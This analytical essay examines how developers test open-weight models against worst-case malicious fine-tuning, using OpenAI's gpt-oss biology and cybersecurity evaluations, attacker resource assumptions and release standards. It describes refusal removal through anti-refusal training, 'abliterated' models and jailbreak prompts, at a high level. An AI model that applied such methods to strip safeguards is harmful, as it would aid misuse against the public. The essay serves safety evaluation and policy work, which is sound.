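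Real attackers will use whatever data they can find. If a developer filtered dangerous material out of a model's training data, a test that gives the attacker none of that material would be misleading, since a real attacker might put it back. One compromise is to allow any data that the specified attacker could plausibly obtain, and to compare the altered model with a person who has the same data but no model.

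### Tools

Anyone can attach tools to published weights, usually for far less than training costs, which favours a strict setting. OpenAI gave its models a web browser or a terminal for running commands on a computer, but its scaffolds were basic. Other researchers had improved results by having one copy of a model delegate work to others, and specialised security software might also have helped.

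Generous tools, like generous data, can obscure what the model contributes. Some tools are also much harder to get than others. Zhang distinguishes resources anyone can use (such as ordinary computers and open-source software), restricted ones (such as university laboratories), and facilities the attacker owns. In biology, access to a laboratory may matter more than any tool attached to the model, so an assessor should ask whether the assumed attacker has it.

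Testers can raise the number of attempts and the working time until the score stops improving, so they do not have to guess exactly how much of each an attacker would allow. Wei and colleagues recommend doing this and showing that the score has stopped improving. They found that not all published evaluations did so.

### Time after release

OpenAI's definition does not specify how long the attacker works or how long after release the attack takes place. Zhang's scheme sets levels for the attacker's working time, from less than a day to more than six months. The date of the attack also matters for an open-weight model, because someone can download the weights now and attack them years later with better methods.

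The developer has much less time than attackers, who have no launch deadline. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, OpenAI asked it for recommendations that could be carried out within 14 business days. That limit is understandable for a company preparing a launch.

There is a reasonable argument for testing only against near-future attacks, as long as other developers keep publishing more capable models. Nobody can run a test with techniques that do not exist yet. By the time those techniques exist, an attacker may prefer a newer model, and improvements to the old one would then matter little. But if regulation kept dangerous new models closed, the old one might remain the best available, and attackers would have good reason to keep improving it.

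### Work that other people publish

Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users run existing software and copy published tricks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can carry out full fine-tuning and build systems around the model. Well-resourced actors have money, computing power, expertise and private data comparable to a model developer's. Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between the groups matters more than any one group, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish a version that ordinary users can download.

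Attackers can already download models with their refusals removed, including thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed in many stages, across several countries. It is therefore unrealistic to test refusals as if every attacker started from the official release. It is harder to know whether a test should also assume that attackers can get models with added abilities. Casper and colleagues cite research that found variants fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but someone who has spent $1 million improving a model for crime may prefer to keep it private.

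A company with a legitimate product has better reasons to publish retrained weights. METR had urged OpenAI to clarify what it assumed about the computing power, expertise and data of attackers with few resources, and OpenAI's published definition did so. METR then pointed out that OpenAI had not asked it to consider whether someone with more resources than the definition allowed could increase the model's dangerous abilities, deliberately or by accident. Its example was a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights for others to develop further. A novice could download the start-up's model for free and benefit from an investment far beyond their own means.

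The start-up need not intend any harm. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a legitimate improvement to a model can also make it more useful for causing harm. They doubt that the original developer could predict or mitigate the risks of every possible modification, and their doubt is the best argument for leaving the start-up out of the test. The start-up decides for itself to publish, and the law could hold it responsible.

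But that leaves gaps. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, someone modifying the larger gpt-oss model would generally become its provider only after using about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost a little over $3 million at the price above. A start-up could spend $2 million on biology training without becoming the provider. Williams and colleagues also warn that people who modify a model may know too little about the original to assess the result properly.

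Tse and colleagues make the strictest recommendation, which is to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights. This would cover METR's start-up, but only a developer with similar resources could run the test. A group able to train an equivalent model from scratch gains little from someone else's weights, so that ability is a natural upper limit, which may be why OpenAI set its limit there. But the start-up could be below that limit, with enough money and biological expertise to retrain a model extensively but not enough to build one, so excluding it needs a separate justification.

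### How long a result stays valid

The cost of a given attack falls as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every 8.4 months, which is a reduction of about 2.7 times a year. If we round this to three and divide the cost by three each year, an attack that costs $1,000,000 when the model comes out would cost about $333,000 after one year and $111,000 after two.

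The estimate is uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which leads to very different costs:

| Halving time | Yearly fall in cost | Cost at release | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 1.8 times | $1,000,000 | $559,000 | $312,000 |
| About 7.6 months (the example) | 3 times | $1,000,000 | $333,000 | $111,000 |
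| 4.5 months | 6.3 times | $1,000,000 | $157,000 | $25,000 |

The underlying research concerns the initial training of models, and fine-tuning may not get cheaper at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from methods that help more as developers train with more computing power. If so, an attacker with a small, fixed budget may benefit less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that models trained on the same budget gained between 0.1 and 1.6 units of capability a year, on its own scale. On the other hand, the 8.4-month figure counts only better methods, and cheaper chips, published datasets and partly modified models would make attacks cheaper still.

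If the cost of training falls threefold each year, a test that imitated a $1 million attacker becomes less informative in two ways. More people can afford to reproduce what the testers achieved. And after two years, $1 million will buy training that would have cost $9 million at release, while the test gives no direct evidence of what that training would achieve. To cover a $1 million attacker two years ahead, the developer would have to spend about $9 million on the test, and three years ahead would take $27 million. A "seven-figure" test could therefore be out of date almost at once or cover that attacker for about two years, so an assessor needs the actual figure and the date.

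How much a fall in the price of fine-tuning matters depends on how quickly extra spending stops making the model more dangerous. If a model is no more dangerous after $1 million of fine-tuning than after $100,000, a lower price lets more people reach that level but probably doesn't raise it much. If the model's score is still rising at the end of the test budget, the result will soon be out of date. A developer could show which is the case by reporting scores at several budgets, such as $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million.

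Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after a material change to the training data, later training methods, model design, tools or form of release. They don't list the passage of time, although they also want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated abilities of successive models have shifted the appropriate threshold for release. It would make sense to add time, because the same budget buys a stronger attack a year later. A developer that holds a tested model back for that long should repeat the test before publishing. Repeating the test after publication can't bring the weights back, but it can warn the people who defend against such attacks, and it gives the developer a better idea of how much margin to leave next time.

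## Running the test: OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the only worst-case fine-tuning test that a developer has published from beginning to end. To avoid helping attackers, Wallace and colleagues described the training only at a high level and did not release the fine-tuned models. But they describe the stages, the kinds of data, the evaluations and the scores, which is enough for an assessor to judge how hard they tried. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they conclude instead that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

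OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release, covers the final version, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those in the fine-tuning paper. Neither the paper nor the model card reports a fine-tuning test of the smaller model.

The test also left out AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. This is one of the three kinds of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, along with biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss had already had extensive training on software and research tasks, so more training would add little, and that it was far from the "High" threshold. OpenAI therefore ran its self-improvement evaluations only on the released model and on a version without refusals.

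OpenAI first tried the method on o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models. METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper with the preliminary o4-mini results and transcripts from the fine-tuned model. Outsiders could therefore criticise the procedure before OpenAI ran it on gpt-oss, and OpenAI changed both the training data and the tests in response.

### Training away refusals, then training for one subject

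OpenAI first used further RL to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate on such requests to near 0 per cent, and it kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Keeping that score matters because clumsy training can damage a model, and testing a damaged model on the dangerous subject would underestimate what a more careful attacker could achieve. OpenAI tested this anti-refusal version separately throughout, so a reader can see how much of a final score came from removing refusals and how much from later steps.

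The researchers then trained two specialised versions, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. They used the same RL system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and kept gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. They were looking for targeted gains in the two subjects and did not expect dramatic changes, since gpt-oss had already had extensive RL on a broad range of tasks.

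For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on public sets of biology and chemistry questions and on internal data. The internal data included a set on practical know-how built with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. OpenAI also reused the material that had trained Deep Research, its tool for long web searches. In early experiments, the model fell furthest below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. OpenAI therefore had o3, a stronger closed model, insert errors into existing protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them. METR had recommended training data closer to the protocol test.

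OpenAI also trained the biology version to use a web browser, alternating between reasoning and searching, because its earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk evaluations. However, a model that can search the web may find the test answers there. For its tests on published protocols and virology, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to look for cheating in the transcripts, and had people review each case the classifier flagged. If a model with a browser scores surprisingly high, leaked answers are one of the more ordinary explanations for an assessor to rule out.

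### Four biology tests and their expert baselines

OpenAI could not have novices try to make a pathogen, so it used four written tests, most of them harmless proxies.

- **ProtocolQA Open-Ended** has 108 questions about commonly published laboratory protocols. Each question introduces a serious error, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI converted the questions from multiple choice to short answers, which makes guessing much harder. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test. Their median score was 42 per cent, and OpenAI set its main baseline at 54 per cent.
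- **TroubleshootingBench**, which OpenAI introduced with gpt-oss, asks similar questions about 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not online. It concentrates on physical technique, such as how to break up a tissue sample. Twelve experts answered one question per protocol, and the baseline is the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4 per cent.
- **Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting** is an unpublished multiple-choice test on things that people tend to know only from working in a field or from having tried a procedure. Experts' most common answers were right 80 per cent of the time, while the 80th-percentile individual scored 63 per cent.
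- **Gryphon Free Response** asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another language model grades them against a detailed rubric, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. The expert baseline is approximately 20 per cent. It is the only one of the four on which the released gpt-oss refused to a substantial degree.

Some of these baselines score individual experts, and others score the most common answer from a group of experts. Taking the most common answer cancels out many individual mistakes, so a group baseline is harder to beat. On the tacit knowledge test, every model OpenAI compared in its model card scored above the 80th-percentile individual and none scored above the group. A developer with such results could truthfully report either that its model outperformed most individual experts or that it fell short of the expert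 group.

Wallace and colleagues describe the 54 per cent baseline on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile expert score, whereas the model card calls it the consensus score. This discrepancy makes no difference for gpt-oss, which scored far below either figure, but it could for a model scoring around 50 per cent.

### What the biology training changed

Wallace and colleagues report the following scores, in per cent. They tested the other companies' open-weight models without a browser or any fine-tuning.

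| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, with browser | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, full biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
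| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Main expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The largest change by far was on Gryphon Free Response, where removing refusals raised the score from 0 to 62.5 per cent before any biology training. The model already had most of this ability, but its refusals had hidden it. On the tacit knowledge test, the browser added about eight points and the extra biology training added 0.3.

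The specialised training helped least on ProtocolQA, the test whose result OpenAI most wanted to know. Despite the new training data on faulty protocols, the fully trained model scored only 1.7 points more than the model before fine-tuning, or roughly two more questions out of 108, and stayed far below the expert baseline. The published results can't distinguish between two plausible explanations. The model may lack the underlying ability, in which case another attacker would also get stuck. Or OpenAI's synthetic data may have been too small or too unlike the real questions, in which case a better data set might succeed.

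ProtocolQA mattered a great deal in the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" in biology. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all four of OpenAI's earlier biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and worse on everything else. But their chart shows o3 about one point ahead on that test, and OpenAI also ranks o3 first in the model card. A one-point gap in either direction is too small to tell the models apart. They were also practically level on Gryphon Free Response. The clear differences are o3's leads of 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench, the two tests that most resemble helping someone whose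 experiment has gone wrong.

The other open-weight models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the group, but seldom by much. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. All three rivals scored within the margin of error of gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response, and two had nominally higher scores. OpenAI had to use jailbreak prompts to get those answers from them. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was ahead of all three by a statistically significant margin even before fine-tuning.

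Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with three unmodified models exaggerates its lead, and say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival. Comparing the first row of the table with the three rivals is fairer, since none of those models had a browser or extra training. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

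The researchers also tried using more computing power per question, by having many copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice question and taking the most common answer, as OpenAI had done with the human experts. This did not improve results on the tacit knowledge test. Copies of one model presumably share the same gaps in knowledge, so a vote among them corrects fewer mistakes than a vote among people with different careers.

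### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, on four tests that OpenAI had not written. They cover work with dangerous pathogens, basic molecular biology, troubleshooting virology experiments, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. Since gpt-oss cannot process images, the virology test used only the 101 questions that do not need them.

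On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on these tests, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The DeepSeek figure is less reliable than it looks because Wallace and colleagues used Perplexity Deep Research as a stand-in for DeepSeek with a browser. Perplexity had implied that this commercial search product was built on DeepSeek's R1 model. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that the browsing set-up for DeepSeek introduced some uncertainty.

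The fine-tuned gpt-oss did less well in SecureBio's broader assessment, which added longer biological design problems, tasks that required tools, and manual red-teaming to the written tests. Overall, SecureBio found that the model was generally better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 but still below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". This matters because a person trying to do harm would need help with a long piece of work, and a model can be worse at that than another model even if it matches it on exam questions.

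Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI ran its own follow-up comparisons and judged both models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If a regulator fixes the list of comparison models months before a release, the list could easily be out of date by the time of the release.

The comparison with o3 is also out of date. A model "close to o3" was close to the best available in August 2025, but would be well behind the best today. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, a later closed model from OpenAI, and found that they exceeded all the expert human scores on its written evaluations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol then beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks.

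### Whether halving the biology data made a difference

Before this testing began, OpenAI had tried to limit what gpt-oss knew. It filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related data sets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini to see whether the cut had reduced its ability in biology.

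gpt-oss and o4-mini score similarly on GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition, so they have roughly the same general ability. OpenAI had not made the same cut to o4-mini's data, so if the cut had worked, o4-mini should have been noticeably better at biology. The researchers gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss to make the comparison fair, and the two models performed similarly on the biology tests.

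The researchers conclude from this that filtering brought the developer no easy benefit, and that an attacker might not get a quick benefit either by training gpt-oss further on the missing biology.

The evidence for both is thin. Halving a data set is a mild intervention, because a fact that appears in two hundred documents will still appear in about a hundred, and the model may learn it just as well. Some of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite removed the dangerous material more thoroughly and found much larger effects. The two models may also differ in other ways that affect biology scores. The comparison tests only the halving, not the separate filter for hazardous material. To measure that filter properly, OpenAI would have had to train a second gpt-oss without it, using around two million chip-hours, which no rule could reasonably demand for a single question. Training small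 models with and without the filter would take less computation, although the results might not carry over to a large one.

### The cybersecurity test

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges came from high-school, college-level and uncategorised sets, and covered subjects including cryptography, web applications and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The model worked in an isolated computer environment with a command line and several standard security tools.

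The researchers held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. They decided when to stop training by using a separate public collection, Cybench, after removing challenges that overlapped with their other sets. A tester who checks the final test repeatedly during training and keeps the best-scoring version will get an inflated score without necessarily having a better model. The high-school and college scores were useless for judging the fine-tuned model because it had trained on those challenges.

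As in biology, a browser could have led the model to published solutions, so the researchers had o3 search for every website that hosted solutions or source code for the challenges, and blocked them all. They also blocked any page containing the right flag and most pages containing a challenge's name, and they saw no cheating.

OpenAI gives models 16 attempts at each challenge and reports the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed (pass@12). On the professional set, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, though within the margin of error, and three percentage points below o3.

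OpenAI also used five simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, four of them easy and one of medium difficulty. Each requires a model to combine several steps, for example moving between machines and exploiting a series of weaknesses in an online shop. Without hints, which were rough plans for reaching the goal, every model scored 0 per cent. The two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0 per cent "unless they were given hints", whereas the model card states that no model solved any scenario even with them.

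OpenAI had no human baseline for any of these tests, although Wallace and colleagues expect that a cybersecurity professional could solve all five networks and most of the CTF challenges. They argue that poor results are a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks by itself, but that good results would not prove it had reached "High".

### Other attempts to raise the cyber score

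Since RL had helped so little, the researchers tried other methods. They collected successful solutions from an internal forerunner of o3 and trained gpt-oss to imitate them. They repeated this with solutions that gpt-oss had rephrased, in case the other model's style was the obstacle. They also had gpt-oss propose several next moves at each step and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought the model level with o3.

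The remaining option was to let the model keep trying. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores so far and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to reach 75 per cent on the professional set. The curve has the form

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α measures how much each new attempt differs from the last. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and extra attempts help less and less.

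The estimate depends heavily on α. Suppose one attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. If attempts are independent (α = 1), the model would reach a 75 per cent chance of at least one success after 28 tries. If α is 0.5, it would need about 730. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a small error in measuring the correlation between attempts could change the estimate from a few dozen tries to many hundreds. The estimate of 367 tries is also far beyond the data if the curve was fitted to about as many attempts as OpenAI's standard test uses.

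The formula also treats every challenge as equally likely to be solved. In practice, the model may solve some in a few attempts and never solve others, however many attempts it makes. Wallace and colleagues call the calculation naive, which seems fair. The target is also a little unclear. They use 75 per cent in the text and the appendix, but in a chart caption they write that it would take hundreds of attempts to reach 50 per cent, which they equate with professional human performance.

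### Why training helped in biology and hardly at all in cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused any of the cyber evaluations, so anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to uncover. CTF challenges are a legitimate hobby and a normal part of security training, which may be why OpenAI's safety training had not taught the model to refuse them.

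The browser was nearly useless too. Even after training with it, the model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing found something helpful in only 4 per cent. This is understandable because the weakness in a particular challenge is described only in solution guides, which OpenAI had blocked, whereas the answer to a question about an obscure laboratory technique may be in a paper.

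Most of the remaining failures came from poor general persistence and tool use rather than a lack of security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood its tools' time limits, made mistakes when calling them, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these skills, so Wallace and colleagues are not surprised that a further 264 security exercises changed little.

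These failures also have a less reassuring interpretation. If a model fails because it mismanages its time, an attacker may not need to retrain it. Better software around the model could track the time, remind it of abandoned ideas and restart it when it stalls. The Princeton-led study by Wei and colleagues found its largest gains from repeated attempts with revised instructions, although it used easier exercises and a different model. OpenAI tried one improvement to the surrounding software, having the model choose among its own suggestions, but a model that misjudges when to give up may well choose poorly there too. So the cyber result is good evidence that more training of this kind would not have helped much, but weaker evidence about what a patient attacker with better tools could achieve.

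### Which way the shortfalls bias the result

Wallace and colleagues are candid about the limits of their work. Some of these limits make gpt-oss look less capable than it is, while others distort only the comparison with rival models:

| Admitted shortfall | Estimate of what gpt-oss can do | Estimate of its lead over other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Small training sets that cover some skills and miss others | Too low | Probably too small |
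| Basic tools and scaffolds | Too low | Probably too small |
| No further pre-training on the filtered material | Too low | Probably too small |
| No fine-tuning of the rival models | No effect | Too large |
| Mostly harmless proxy tests, with rankings that change from test to test | Unclear | Unclear |
| Random noise, especially in the cyber tests | Either way | Either way |
| Scores treated as the only thing that matters | Unclear | Unclear |

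The cybersecurity training set covered cryptography well but had no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. For biology, the researchers had to combine public, internal and synthetic data because experts must curate such material carefully. They describe the resulting dataset as small and incomplete.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that a better scaffold might combine gpt-oss with other models or use a separate model to pick the best of several answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can try either method without OpenAI's training system. This shortfall is more worrying than the lack of data because it is probably the easiest one for an outsider to make up.

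Leaving out further pre-training could matter most in biology, since Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge about the world rather than on reasoning. They concede that restoring the filtered documents might have achieved more than their own method, but they also suggest, based on the o4-mini comparison, that attackers may not make quick gains this way. These claims are in tension, and although both can be true if the gains are real but expensive, OpenAI did not run the experiment that would settle the question.

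Each of these three shortfalls can only lower the measured risk, so the true worst case for the assumed attacker is at least as bad as the measured one. OpenAI gives no estimate of how much worse it might be. A future developer could get some idea by improving one element at a time and reporting the gain from each, much as the biology table separates the effects of refusals, browsing and training. If the last and best scaffold still added several points, the developer stopped testing too soon.

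The proxy tests are harder to classify. A high score on written questions may exaggerate the danger, since a novice also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. But four tests could easily miss an important kind of help. The Gryphon questions are also of little use for judging which models are more dangerous, because every model that answered them scored above 60 per cent, against an expert baseline of about 20.

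Scores also don't measure how trustworthy a model is. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, without a browser, gave wrong answers to 78 per cent of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. A novice who can't tell a confident mistake from good advice would get less help from such a model than its biology scores suggest. An expert could check its answers and would waste less time. Wallace and colleagues mention that two models with the same scores might differ in how often they make false statements and how easily they can be fine-tuned, but they did not measure how either affects the risk.

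## Deciding whether the result permits release

After the developer has fine-tuned and measured the model, somebody has to decide whether the developer may publish the weights. Under an absolute standard, the decision depends on whether the altered model reaches a capability threshold, regardless of what other models can do. Under a marginal standard, it depends on how much the model adds to the harm that people could already cause with public models and tools.

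There is a strong case for applying the marginal standard to a single release. If a strong open-weight model is already on Hugging Face, keeping an equally strong one private does little good, because an attacker can download the existing one. But this assumes that the existing model was safe enough to publish. If its developer never tested it, later developers can still use it as their baseline, so the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

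An absolute standard also needs a baseline. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology requires "meaningful counterfactual uplift" to novices, which means help they could not have got otherwise. If the alternatives are textbooks and a search engine, the threshold stays in roughly the same place from year to year. If they include the best open-weight model of the day, a very dangerous model might not reach the threshold if its predecessor was nearly as dangerous. A rule with an absolute threshold should therefore state the baseline and keep it fixed.

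### OpenAI's reference models

OpenAI applied both standards to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave added harm more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do little once the weights are public. This reasoning is slightly odd, because irreversibility is normally a reason for a stricter test, and a marginal comparison makes the test stricter only if the model must also meet the absolute standard.

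To apply the absolute standard, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had already placed below "High". A model that does worse than o3 on the relevant tests is presumably below "High" too, so OpenAI could reach a conclusion without stating what score would count as "High". In July 2025 it treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so the threshold lay somewhere between that product and o3. But if gpt-oss had scored clearly above o3, the comparison would not have shown whether it was "High".

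The researchers also used o3 to represent what attackers could already get from closed models. An attacker might trick a closed model into answering, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, so for biology they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. They accurately call this an upper bound, since a real attacker has to get past refusals and risks losing the account. The comparison therefore overstates how much closed models help attackers, which makes gpt-oss seem to add less than it does.

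The comparison with open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. OpenAI did not fine-tune the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, so it overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. It still found that risk small, so equal treatment would probably have strengthened the case for release. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that a rival model that beats gpt-oss without being fine-tuned itself really is more capable.

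The missing fine-tuning is less reassuring under the absolute standard, because the published scores understate the three rivals' worst-case abilities. Some public models may already have been closer to "High" than anyone had measured. An official also can't count on every developer to err toward caution. A company that wanted a flattering result could fine-tune its rivals' models thoroughly and its own half-heartedly. A rule could prevent this by requiring a developer to put at least as much effort into fine-tuning its own model as any model it uses for comparison.

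Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI's approach for relying on "a moving target" and the company's own framework, without external oversight. They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Each such release raises the baseline for the next developer that applies a marginal standard, even though nobody outside the releasing company knows how dangerous the model becomes after fine-tuning.

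### Small increases that add up

Suppose a rule sets the absolute threshold at a score of 60 and allows each release to score up to 5 points more than the best public model. Five releases follow, and the first adds little to what is already available.

| Release | Score | Increase | Marginal test (at most 5 points) | Absolute test (below 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | Small | Pass | Pass |
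| Second | 49 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Third | 53 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Fourth | 57 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Fifth | 61 | 4 | Pass | Fail |

Every release passes the marginal test, but the last scores 16 points above the first and exceeds the threshold. Five different companies could have made these releases, each truthfully reporting a small increase. Once the fifth model is public, the marginal test alone would allow the next one to score 66.

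Wallace and colleagues write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends comparing marginal risk with a fixed level of risk.

Regulators could fix this by freezing the baseline, so that every developer compares its model with the best one that was public on a certain date. In the example, the third release would then fail, since it is 8 points above the first. But a frozen baseline turns the marginal test into a second absolute threshold, here at 50, which is well below the level anyone considered dangerous. Using the threshold of 60 directly would be simpler.

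How a rule combines the two tests matters more. If a model must pass both, nobody may publish a model that scores 60 or more, and nobody may make a large jump below that level. If passing either is enough, the threshold stops mattering as soon as one developer ignores it, perhaps from a country where the rule doesn't apply. But after a foreign company has published a model scoring 61, a rule requiring both tests would still stop a domestic company from publishing an equal one, with little gain in safety. The rule could allow an official to make an exception in such cases, after confirming that the foreign model reaches that score under the same fine-tuning.

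Comparisons with the best closed models also change over time. Tse and colleagues suggest using them to decide how much scrutiny a release needs, with intensive evaluation and outside audits for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. This is a sensible way to use limited testing capacity, but a model well below the frontier today could easily be more capable than o3, which was near the frontier when OpenAI tested gpt-oss, so a developer could end up doing less testing on a more dangerous model.

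### How certain a score is

The example treats each score as exact, but a test score is an estimate, because the same model would have scored somewhat differently with other questions or on another run. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, 95 per cent of such ranges would contain the true score.

Small tests have wide intervals. On a test of 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, a score of 57 has an interval of roughly 47 to 67. The fourth release in the example might therefore already be over the threshold, and an assessor would struggle to tell a 4-point step from chance. Narrowing the interval to 52 to 62 would take about 380 questions, far more than ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench has.

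Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their intervals are several points wide, especially in cybersecurity, which makes it hard to say whether two models are comparable. They calculated the cybersecurity intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each challenge. This accounts for chance variation in the attempts but not in the choice of challenges, so the intervals are probably too narrow as a guide to the model's wider ability. They also describe cutting off the bottom and top 5 per cent of results, which gives a 90 per cent interval, but the chart's caption calls it 95 per cent. This slip does not affect the findings about gpt-oss, but a similar one could decide a close case, so a rule should specify how to calculate the intervals.

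A rule that blocks a model only when its score is significantly above the threshold could reward poor testing, because using fewer questions widens the interval and makes significance harder to show. A rule that accepts "no significant difference" from existing models has the same problem. An assessor could avoid this by comparing the top of the interval with the threshold. With 100 questions, the releases scoring 45 and 49 would pass, since their intervals reach about 55 and 59, but the one scoring 53 would fail, since its interval reaches 63. With 380 questions, the release scoring 53 would also pass, which gives developers a good reason to run larger tests.

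This builds a safety margin into the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that regulatory documents, including the EU's Code of Practice, call for such a margin, but that companies often leave it out when they apply capability thresholds. The statistical interval doesn't account for the possibility that a better attacker would have raised the score, and adding test questions can't fix that.

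A model whose interval straddles the threshold can be given a restricted release. Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones. A developer can publish the weights in the green zone, where the risk is acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions, and must suspend the release in the red zone. In the yellow zone, it can offer the model through a service it controls, or only to vetted researchers, while it considers whether to publish the weights. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, reportedly did something similar with its GLM-5.3 model, having vetted security partners evaluate it first, then widening access through a programming interface, and publishing the weights last. Such a sequence only delays an irreversible step unless the developer is willing to stop before publishing the weights.

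### Fixing the threshold before the test

A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the scores can choose one that its model passes. In OpenAI's earlier results, o3 had beaten the experts on every biology test except ProtocolQA. If "High" had meant beating them on most tests, o3 would have been "High" and could not have served as a safe reference for gpt-oss, but if it meant beating them on every test, o3 was below it. A company that wanted to release a model could reasonably defend either rule.

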